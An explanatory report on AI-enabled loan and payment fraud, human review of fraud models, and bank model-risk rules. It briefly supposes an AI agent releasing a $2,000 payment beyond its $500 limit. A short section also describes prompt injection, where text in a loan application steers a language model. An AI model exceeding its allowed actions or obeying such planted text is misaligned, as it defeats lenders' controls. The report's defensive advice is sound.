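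Bank chiefs disagree about the cause. At a parliamentary hearing in November, the heads of ANZ and Westpac pointed to the growing role of mortgage brokers, while the head of Commonwealth Bank mentioned several causes, including AI (Ell, 2026, *CBA fights fraud with new AI tool*).

Surveys can make the problem look better measured than it is. Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026) describes a commercial survey in which 18% of 1,018 borrowers had used AI to create or alter loan documents. The survey did not separate false documents from truthful ones, such as a neatly formatted letter, so the headline overstates the finding.

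The FBI began counting AI-related complaints in its report for 2025. It received 22,364, in which victims reported losing $893 million, out of nearly $21 billion for all online crime (KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026)). Most of these losses came from scams such as false investments, and the figures don't measure how often forged documents deceived banks. IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints, uses "AI Related" as an extra label on another type of crime. The bureau said the true figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims may not recognize a cloned voice, or may suspect one where there was none.

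The strongest claims come from companies that sell defences. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that criminals use deepfakes when opening accounts and get past identity checks with faked selfies, but they do not say how often. The banks' figures show no surge in the kinds of fraud where one might appear. Losses from card accounts opened in someone else's name fell by 17% to £16.1 million in 2025, telephone-banking losses were the lowest on record, and losses to criminals posing as banks or police were the lowest since 2020. AI may still account for a growing share of these frauds, and banks may record some undetected forgeries as ordinary bad debts.

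A lender considering a forgery detector should test it at a realistic base rate, as it would a fraud model, and include forgeries made with newer tools than the ones in the detector's training data. It should also allow for forgers trying more than once. If five lenders each use a detector that catches 90% of forgeries, and the results are independent, someone who sends a new forgery to each lender has a 41% chance of getting at least one through.

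### Instructions inside a submitted document

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the document it is reading as text, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. Words in a loan application, an invoice or a contract can therefore steer the model's answer, even if a human reader would overlook them. Security researchers have repeatedly shown this with widely used models, and no known defence works every time. How often such attacks succeed depends on the model, the task and the safeguards, so a rate published for one product is a poor guide to another. A business should test its own system and repeat the test after every update.

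The safest precaution is to limit what the model can do. If the model only copies the stated income into a field, and separate software compares that figure with the employer's records, an applicant who tricks the model can make it enter the wrong income but cannot make it approve the loan. The drawback is that the business loses some of the automation it was paying for.

### Defences and what they cost

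**Checking at source** means lenders don't have to judge whether a document looks genuine. After AUSTRAC's investigation, two Australian banking associations supported giving lenders access to verified tax data, according to Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe*. AUSTRAC's chief executive said that money is much harder to recover once the loan has been paid out, according to The Adviser's *AUSTRAC refers brokers to authorities in mortgage fraud probe*. But applicants give up some privacy, and tax records can be out of date, especially for people who have just changed jobs or started a business. Tax records can also be misleading, because a shell company could report a false salary to the tax office. Some suspects in the investigation used shell companies and fake invoices, according to MPA's *AUSTRAC refers hundreds over alleged mortgage fraud*.

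**Features that are costly to fake** reduce the number of applicants who can reach the threshold. In the savings example, the lender could use the average balance over a year instead of the balance on one day. If showing an extra €1,000 then cost €150 instead of €40, only applicants within about €1,300 of the threshold would bother to do it. However, the lender would lose applicants whose accounts are only a few months old.

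**Random audits** can deter cheating by adding a risk of punishment. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that research on these games has neglected this risk. The lender in the example would first have to ask applicants to declare that the savings are their own, so that an audit could show the declaration to be false. If a false declaration costs the applicant €1,000, auditing one in five removes the €200 gain even for someone who is a single euro short. At €50 per audit, checking a fifth of 400 approved applicants costs €4,000, far less than the €48,000 the lender lost to gaming. This assumes that audits always find the truth and that applicants believe in the penalty, and a criminal with a stolen identity has little to lose from an audit or a penalty.

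**Secrecy** has almost no drawbacks at first, but Hardt and colleagues warn that it does not last, because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from the decisions. It also conflicts with US law, which requires lenders to give refused borrowers specific reasons, though a lender can do this without publishing its exact threshold. If the reason affects repayment and is hard to fake, such as heavy debts, disclosure may even help the lender, because the easiest way for the applicant to pass next time is to owe less. A payment company has more freedom to keep its fraud rules secret, but an honest customer then has a harder time finding out why a payment failed.

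## Dividing decisions between the model and human reviewers

A fraud team that uses approve, review and block thresholds needs evidence that the tool's automatic approvals and blocks are accurate enough today, and that human reviewers decide the remaining cases better than the tool would.

### When a tool may act alone

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a procedure for deciding which payments a fraud model may handle without review. A manager first sets an error limit for each automatic action, such as 2% fraud among approved payments. Then, in every period (a day, for example), the team follows these steps:

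1. It picks a random share of payments to audit, including some that the model would approve or block by itself.
2. It counts only the audits whose outcomes have had time to arrive, which Deng calls matured labels.
3. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors among the audited payments and calculates an upper bound on the error rate.
4. It adds an allowance for the age of the evidence, since the error rate may have risen in the meantime.
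5. It lets the model act alone where the total stays within the limit, and sends everything else to a person.

The test for each threshold is

U + L × g ≤ α,

where U is the upper bound, L the most that the error rate could rise per period, g the average age of the audits in periods, and α the limit. When the audits contain no errors, U comes from the same formula as the earlier vendor test with no errors in 300 cases. Deng requires far more than 95% confidence, because the procedure tests many thresholds in many periods.

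On one day, a model could approve low-scoring online payments only if the upper bound on their fraud rate was within a 2% limit. Of 6,643 earlier low-scoring payments whose audits had final results, 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent, which put the upper bound at 1.906%. The model therefore approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. People reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so they checked 24.4% of the day's payments. Of the approved payments, 1.48% turned out to be fraudulent. The earlier audits were 15 days old on average, but the upper bound included no allowance for a rise in fraud since then. An allowance of 0.01 percentage points a day would have raised it to 2.06%, and the model could not have used the same score threshold.

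Deng proves that some assumption about change is unavoidable. The outcomes of today's payments are not yet known, so past outcomes and today's scores are consistent with today's automatic approvals containing no fraud or being entirely fraudulent. No calculation from those data alone can guarantee today's error rate. Managers therefore have to choose L, and if they set it too low, the guarantee no longer holds at the stated limit.

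| Data | Decided automatically | Total review workload | Decided automatically if risk may rise by 2.5% of the limit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| European card payments (ULB) | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

The first two columns of figures add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automatic decisions. Both columns rely on the assumption that the error rate has not changed since the audits, which is hard to defend in fraud detection. For online payments, the last column allows for the error rate rising by only 0.05 percentage points a day, and even then almost no decisions can be automated. Only the Bitcoin data supported any automatic blocking.

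These results come from a single-author preprint that simulated the audits and delays on public data. They show what is mathematically possible, but no analyst reviewed any payments, so they are not evidence of what a fraud team would save.

Auditing more cases can reduce the total workload. On the online payments, auditing 5% of cases led to a total workload of 27.0%, because there was too little evidence to automate many decisions. Auditing 10% cut the workload to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. The workload can also peak above its average. On the European card data, people would have had to review every payment in at least one hour out of 20.

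### Whether people and models decide better together

Deng's procedure sends every unsupported case to a person, which helps only if people decide those cases well. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from over 100 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

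Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI in 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 0.35 estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 results because most experiments did not test the AI alone, and without that test there is no way to tell whether the person made the AI's decisions worse.

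Unlike most of these experiments, a review band contains the cases where the model is least certain, and a reviewer may be able to phone the customer. To find out whether its reviewers help, a business can compare the model alone, people alone and the two together on the same kinds of case.

### Fraud analysts with and without a score

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested three professional fraud analysts on past orders from a large online shop. The shop's model scored orders from 0 to 1,000, approved those below 500 and rejected those above 617. The analysts reviewed the orders in between, 15% of which were fraudulent, and could approve an order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. They judged 500 orders under each condition.

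| What the analysts saw | Fraud caught | Honest orders declined | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 49% | 19% | 5.9% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 49% | 12% | 2.2% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and explanation (three methods) | 38% to 41% | 8% to 12% | 2.6% to 3.2% | 58 to 67 seconds |
| Details, score and random explanation | 39% | 10% | 1.2% | 56 seconds |

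The score helped the analysts decline fewer honest orders without missing more fraud. It also made them faster, though about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating fewer orders, because the researchers counted each escalation as ten minutes. Practice may have helped too, as the analysts saw the conditions in order, starting with the details alone.

The explanations listed the six facts that had most influenced the score. They slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and explanations made of random facts did about as well. Yet analysts said they were certain of 36% of their decisions with one type of explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone. The lower share of fraud caught could reflect chance or real harm, and each condition included too few frauds (about 75) to tell which. Some of the researchers work for the vendor Feedzai, but a finding that explanations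 don't help does not obviously promote its products.

With the score, the analysts judged 82% of orders correctly, less than the 85% they would have got right by approving everything. Their reviews were still worthwhile because a missed fraud costs more than a declined honest order. At the study's prices, their mistakes cost 8.9% of the possible revenue. Approving everything would have cost about 13%, if fraudulent and honest orders were of similar value.

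The thresholds also change when reviewers miss half of the fraud. At the prices in the earlier example, perfect reviewers were worth using for payments with a fraud probability between 2% and 80%. With these analysts' error rates, the range shrinks to between about 6% and 11%. Above that range, blocking the payment is cheaper than reviewing it.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same analysts, concluded instead that showing them the score made them less accurate. Half of the orders in that test were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would see at work. With one type of explanation, they caught 27% of the fraud and declined 10% of honest orders, an accuracy of 59%. On the normal mix of orders, the same rates would give an accuracy of about 80%. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unusual mix may also have affected how the analysts judged the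 orders.

### Bankers who disregarded good advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Each banker saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. The applicants were real people who had already decided how much of a small sum to pay back, and the banker's pay depended on what a chosen applicant had repaid.

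Some participants had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The two groups followed their models equally often. Participants without advice slightly favoured women, while those with the generic model favoured men.

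The participants did not follow either model closely. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. The researchers call this unwillingness to accept a machine's advice algorithm aversion. A loan officer might do better in practice, because they could ask for a bank statement or ring an employer, while the participants saw only the facts the model had used.

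### Following too much and overruling too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. A reviewer can miss a fraud because no alert appeared, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The bankers show that people can also reject good advice, and the same reviewer can make both mistakes in different cases.

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its reviewers overrule 60 of the 100 wrong decisions but also 90 of the right ones. The number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 870. If all errors are equally serious, overrides help only when more than half of them are right, and here only 40% are. A firm that reports how many errors its reviewers caught should therefore also report how many they introduced.

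The same problem appeared in an American court that gave a judge risk scores to help decide which defendants to release before trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions and that the judge's overrides were not reliably correct.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's explanations help reviewers. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from generative AI when its output included explanations, but it presents this as a hypothesis because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive. This may have happened in the Redgrave comparison, where the expert changed some of his decisions after reading the model's reasons.

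If nearly all alerts are false, reviewers may stop examining each one properly, a problem known as alert fatigue. Most research on it concerns hospitals and computer security. A fraud team can easily miss it in its ordinary statistics. At the large US banks described earlier, about 4% of money-laundering alerts led to a report, so an analyst who dismissed every alert unread would agree with a careful colleague about 96% of the time. Deng's workload figures also cannot show the effect, because they count every review as one unit of work, however long the queue is.

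### Whether oversight rules ask too much of people

Many rules on automated decisions rely on people to catch the machine's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says human involvement is increasingly seen as a necessary safeguard against errors such as bias and misclassification.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents and argues that the policies rely on abilities most people lack. Reviewers are supposed to overrule the algorithm when it is wrong, understand how it works, and weigh all the other evidence independently. Green cites experiments in which people's overrides were usually mistaken and explanations made them trust wrong advice more. Automation bias persisted even after training and instructions to check the algorithm.

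Organizations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green considers checking a prediction harder than making one from scratch. He also thinks oversight rules can do harm by making a poor tool seem safe. When the tool fails, the managers and vendors who chose it and designed the process can blame the employee who approved the decision.

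Human review can serve purposes other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, links human oversight to accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. Someone refused a loan may reasonably want a person to hear her case and take responsibility for the decision, even if it doesn't change. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argue from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

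Green acknowledges that staff at a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of their tool's errors, and that better-designed review could bring some improvement. His argument seems strongest when reviewers have the same facts as a more accurate model, and weaker when they can find out something new, for example by asking a customer whether she made the payment.

### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

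A review band sends a case to a person because the model is uncertain, even if the person would do worse. Learning to defer also takes the person's expected accuracy into account. For a case with facts x, the software sends it to reviewer j if

P(reviewer j is right | x) − P(model is right | x) > c,

where c is the cost of a review, expressed as a share of the cost of an error. The invented figures below show how this differs from an ordinary review band when c is 5%.

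| Type of order | Model right | Reviewer A right | Reviewer B right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards bought at night | 60% | 55% | 52% | Model |
| Large order, foreign address | 70% | 77% | 92% | Reviewer B |
| Regular customer, new device | 85% | 94% | 80% | Reviewer A |
| Small order, known address | 98% | 95% | 94% | Model |

An ordinary review band would send the gift cards to a person because the model is least certain about them. The business would then pay for a review that made its decisions worse.

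The middle columns are hard to obtain. Ten reviewers and six types of order require 60 estimates of accuracy. Measuring each to within 5 percentage points could take 385 cases with known outcomes, or about 23,000 in total. Statistical models can reduce that number by assuming that some reviewers or types of order are alike. But the estimates go out of date as reviewers gain experience, tire and leave.

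Ordinary work records can also give the wrong error rates for reviewers. If a manager sends the hardest cases to the best reviewer, that reviewer may look like the worst. Assigning some cases at random is the most reliable solution. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) develops a method for records in which past decisions depended on unrecorded information. Its tests include a lending example and a version of the method that chooses between individual experts instead of picking one at random.

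A business also has to limit how many cases it sends to each reviewer. Otherwise, Reviewer B would get every large foreign order, and the workload might make her less accurate.

### Michigan's fraud findings without review

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The system cost $52 million and was partly meant to take human review out of the claims process, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). A state court wrote in *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity* that MiDAS "searched for discrepancies" in people's records. Its failure shows what can happen when nobody checks automatic accusations, but is little evidence of how accurate machine learning is in business, because MiDAS was a public agency's largely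 rule-based system.

Michigan later reviewed 62,784 cases from the period up to August 2015 in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of them by itself, and the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 85% of those findings. In the other 22,589, the computer had flagged possible fraud and referred the case to staff.

WKAR (2017), a Michigan public broadcaster, reported that about 44,000 findings, or 70% of the total, were wrong. Together these figures imply that the state also reversed about 44% of the findings in which staff had taken part. Findings made with and without staff may have involved different kinds of case, so the difference in reversal rates does not show exactly how much staff helped. But staff involvement clearly did not make the findings reliable.

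Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a widely quoted error rate of 93% before the state had finished its review. All of these figures are the share of accusations that the state withdrew, not the share of all claimants whom the system wrongly accused.

People lost wages and tax refunds before Michigan admitted the mistakes. WKAR reports that the state agreed to refund $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

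The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and since then only trained staff have made them, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency could have found the problem much sooner by auditing a small random sample. At an error rate of 85%, a sample of 20 computer decisions would have contained about 17 wrong ones. Appeals were no substitute for an audit, because nobody had appealed any of the tens of thousands of wrong findings in the review.

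### Testing the reviewers

A business can test its reviewers by having them record a decision before they see the model's. Participants in the experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) did this, judging loan applications alone and then with advice. Green cites evidence that making a preliminary decision can improve the final one. Comparing the two decisions also measures automation bias directly. If a reviewer was right at first and the model was wrong in 200 cases, and she switched to the model's answer in 60 of them, bad advice misled her in 30% of those cases. The business should also count how often she kept a wrong answer when the model was right. Since deciding twice takes longer, reviewers can do it for a random tenth of cases.

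The team can also add old cases with known outcomes to the review queue, some with a deliberately wrong recommendation. About 96 wrong recommendations are enough to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share that reviewers catch. The test also needs cases with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who overruled everything would get a perfect score. Test cases need to be rare and look ordinary, because an unusual amount of fraud can change how people judge. They must also not affect real customers. Comparing results at the start and end of a shift, or on quiet and busy days, would reveal alert fatigue.

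Time per case is easy to record but hard to interpret on its own. If opening and reading a customer's payment history takes 20 seconds, a reviewer who decides in 10 has not read it. But the fraud analysts worked faster with a score and caught no less fraud, so a short time doesn't prove carelessness. It is a reason to check that reviewer's results on seeded cases.

Reviewers also need the power to overrule the model. Green notes that some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, which makes agreeing easier. A firm can reduce this pressure by also asking for written reasons for a random sample of agreements. In follow-up interviews, participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the model and for feedback on whether their decisions were right. The firm should check how many overrides took effect and how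 many proved correct. If reviewers almost never overrule the model, it may be very accurate, or they may be approving whatever it recommends. The firm can tell which by checking how many of the seeded errors they caught.

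## Rules, records and responsibility for the model

Reviewers can overrule a model in individual cases, but someone also has to decide whether the business should use it at all, and remedy any harm it does to people. Banks call this work model risk management, and bank regulators wrote most of the guidance on it. Those regulators don't oversee merchants or law firms, but these businesses could follow the same steps.

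### A credit model from inventory to retirement

*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), describes the whole process, starting with the inventory, a bank's central list of its models. The table shows an entry for an imaginary model that scores personal loan applications, with most of the facts OSFI expects a bank to record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
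| Model and version | Personal-loan default score, version 3.2 |
| Origin | Built by the bank; uses a credit score bought from a vendor |
| Risk rating | High |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Developer, reviewer, approver | Analytics team, validation team, model risk committee |
| Approved use | Loans of up to €15,000 |
| Limitation | Not for applicants with under a year of credit history |
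| Last and next review | March 2026, March 2027 |
| Monitoring status | Within limits |

The risk rating depends largely on how much harm the model could do. Suppose the bank makes 20,000 of these loans a year, earning €500 on each one repaid and losing €5,000 on each default, as in the earlier examples. If the model's errors raised the default rate by one percentage point, the bank would have 200 more defaults and earn €1.1 million less a year. By contrast, a poor forecast of calls to the bank's help line might cost a few thousand euros in overtime. OSFI also wants the rating to reflect the model's complexity and autonomy, the quality of its data and its effect on customers. The rating determines how often reviewers check the model and how senior its approver must be.

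People who did not build the model then validate it. In this example, they repeat the out-of-time test and find that applicants with less than a year of credit history default 11% of the time, while the model predicts 7%. The bank would lose money on this group. OSFI allows a bank to approve a model with a known weakness if something compensates for it, so the committee approves this one only for applicants with at least a year of history and leaves the rest to loan officers. The limit works best if the software enforces it, because a busy branch may not consult the inventory. If the credit-card department later wants to use the same score to set spending limits, that new use needs its own review.

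After launch, the owner compares actual defaults with predicted ones, and a result outside the agreed limits triggers another review. The bank should decide in advance what it will use if the model fails. When a new version replaces the model, the bank warns everyone who depends on the old score, including the teams whose own models use it as an input. OSFI advises keeping the retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback. The bank will also need it if someone later questions an old decision.

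### What British supervisors found

Banks do not always follow their own procedures. In 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reviewed how firms govern machine-learning models. Its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describes firms whose policies required every machine-learning model to be rated at least medium complexity, but whose inventories listed some as low. A model rated too low gets too little scrutiny at every later step.

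Firms often said that how often they monitored a model depended on its rating, but most had no numerical limits in their policies. The PRA considers current monitoring too infrequent, and says that even checks every six months may not be enough for a model that recalibrates itself. If the loan model in the example went wrong just after a six-monthly check, the bank would make about 10,000 loans before the next check.

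The PRA also advises firms to track small changes to a model. Ten adjustments that each raise the approval rate by half a percentage point might all be too minor to require a review, but together they raise it by five points. The PRA warns that popular explanation methods, including Shapley values, can rank correlated inputs in the wrong order, so a validator who relies on the ranking may approve a model for the wrong reasons.

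The PRA did not publish how many firms had each fault, so these findings do not show how common the faults are. It presented the findings to 21 firms (PRA, 2025), but it may have reviewed a different number.

### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise American banks replaced their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, supersedes both SR 11-7, the main American text on model risk since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issues the same guidance and also withdraws the agency's handbook for examiners on model risk and a 1997 document on credit-scoring models.

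The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that use many complex models or do unusual business. Their definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It would probably exclude a rule-based system like Michigan's MiDAS, even though MiDAS wrongly accused people.

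The new guidance keeps most of SR 11-7's validation process. It still describes checks by objective experts with enough standing to get a model changed, and comparisons of the model's output with real outcomes. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it tells users about the model's limitations and takes precautions such as restricting its use. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas the new guidance sets no interval.

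The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even if the vendor will not reveal its code, data or method. The bank should learn how the model works and how well it performs, and keep comparing its output with actual results. It can do this with the blind tests and shadow runs described earlier.

None of this is enforceable. The Federal Reserve and the OCC state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, states in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that non-compliance "alone" will not. A footnote in the full text likewise allows the agencies to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. An examiner therefore cannot criticize a bank merely for having no inventory, but could do so if the bank had lost track of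 a model that was making unlawful decisions.

### Arguments over the lighter approach

The agencies argue that models differ in risk and that a practice suited to one bank may not suit another. Matching scrutiny to risk is sensible when validators are scarce. A team with 2,000 working days a year and 200 models to check could give each model 10 days. If 20 models carry most of the risk, the team could instead spend 50 days on each of those and still have more than five for each of the others. A detailed rulebook would also go out of date quickly, and compliance would cost small banks more in proportion to their size.

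Critics object mainly to gaps in the agencies' guidance and to limits on what examiners can do. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many concerns about AI by themselves. In October 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her letter was mainly about cyber threats, but the policies also affect how examiners deal with a badly tested credit model.

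Others think the existing powers are enough. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still manage risks the guidance does not cover. Harker (2026) says in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools.

The $30 billion threshold seems hard to defend from a borrower's point of view. A wrong refusal does the same harm whatever the size of the bank, and if 50 small banks buy the same scoring model, a fault in it could affect as many people as a fault at one large bank. The guidance covers risks that build up across one bank's models, but not the risk of many banks depending on one supplier. State regulators may fill some of the gap. They supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for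 examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

It is too early to tell whether banks have cut back on validation since April. Outsiders may never find out, because examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential.

### Generative AI and the missing request for information

The April guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It may therefore cover only part of a loan decision. If a language model reads an applicant's income from her payslips and a classifier uses that figure to estimate her risk, the guidance covers the classifier, but the bank's general risk controls have to cover the language model.

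In April, the agencies said that they would soon publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including these systems. The OCC repeated the promise in its spring report, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The request does not seem to have appeared by the end of November, so its questions are still unknown. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request that the FDIC did publish, on how technology examinations could distinguish careless adoption of new tools from controlled experiments.

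Examiners have begun to ask about AI agents. Unnamed sources told Reuters in October that the three agencies wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, whether banks can audit the agents' decisions and how banks would shut the agents down (Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026)).

On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title comes from the US government's new term for AI. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This is a better test than the April definition, which excludes simple rules regardless of what they control.

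Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors that place a use in one of four risk tiers: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and how well it can trace where the system came from. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) includes real-time credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds among the uses likely to get closer attention.

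Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that an action outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose a bank allows an agent to release held payments of up to $500, and the agent releases an honest customer's payment of $2,000. The limit did not work, and the next payment might be a fraud. The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

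### Britain, Canada and the European Union

The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) has applied since 17 May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. They apply to models using any technology, whether the bank built or bought them. A senior manager must take responsibility for the process, and firms must update a self-assessment at least once a year and share the findings with their boards (PRA, 2023). The principles cover only firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller lenders. Those lenders still have general duties to treat customers properly. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Britain's conduct regulator has made no new rules for AI and relies on existing ones.

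Canada's new version of E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and will cover all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. The current version applies only to institutions that take deposits, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management*. The regulator, OSFI, chose the May date after it had proposed a 12-month introduction and the industry had asked for three years.

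The EU's AI Act (2024), which is backed by fines, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Models that refuse loans to individuals will therefore have to meet requirements on data, documentation, logging and accuracy that don't apply to models that block payments, although a wrongly blocked payment can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Models that assess loans to companies are also outside the high-risk category, because it covers only the creditworthiness of individuals.

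Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop them. Companies using these systems must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The experiments on human reviewers suggest that this will not be enough unless someone also measures how well the reviewers perform. The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but has postponed them to December 2027.

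| Rules | Who they cover | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | In effect, not enforceable |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Examiners of national banks | In use, creates no duties for banks |
| UK SS1/23 | Firms that use their own models to calculate capital | In effect as a supervisory expectation |
| Canada's new E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Starts on 1 May 2027 |
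| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Developers and users of systems that assess individuals | Starts in December 2027 |

Older laws already bind lenders. In the United States, for example, lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit and must not discriminate. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to contest a fully automated refusal and have a person reconsider it. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be a fully automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

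### Who answers for a vendor's error

American, British and Canadian regulators all expect a bank to manage a model it buys much as it would manage one it built. From a refused applicant's point of view, the lender made the decision, and US law makes the lender responsible for giving accurate reasons. Vendors can also have duties of their own. American credit bureaus, for example, must investigate when consumers dispute information in their files.

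Whether the lender can recover its money from the vendor depends on their contract. Suppose a faulty score costs the lender €300,000 in compensation and staff time, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of €60,000. The lender bears the remaining €240,000 even if the vendor admits the mistake.

The OCC's framework raises the question of who is contractually responsible for model errors, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. It also warns that an existing vendor may add AI features or change the underlying model while the contract stays the same. The bank's inventory would then describe a product it no longer uses. Mayer Brown suggests writing the permitted actions into the contract in testable terms and keeping the contract and the inventory consistent. The advice is sound because a vague limit is hard to enforce, though the firm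 earns money from negotiating such contracts.

Insurance may not cover the difference. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage. The growth rate is a poor guide to the number of cases, because the technology was barely in use in 2021.

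### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

The facts about each model in OSFI's list are not enough to explain what happened to one applicant. Suppose a bank refuses a woman in March because its model puts her risk of default at 9.4%, above the 9.1% threshold. In June, the credit bureau corrects a mistake in her file. To find out whether the mistake mattered, the bank has to replace the wrong value and rerun the March version of the model. If her risk falls to 7.8%, the bank should have approved her. Using a version retrained in May would mix the effects of the correction and the retraining.

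For each decision, the bank therefore needs:

- every input as the model received it, with its source and date;
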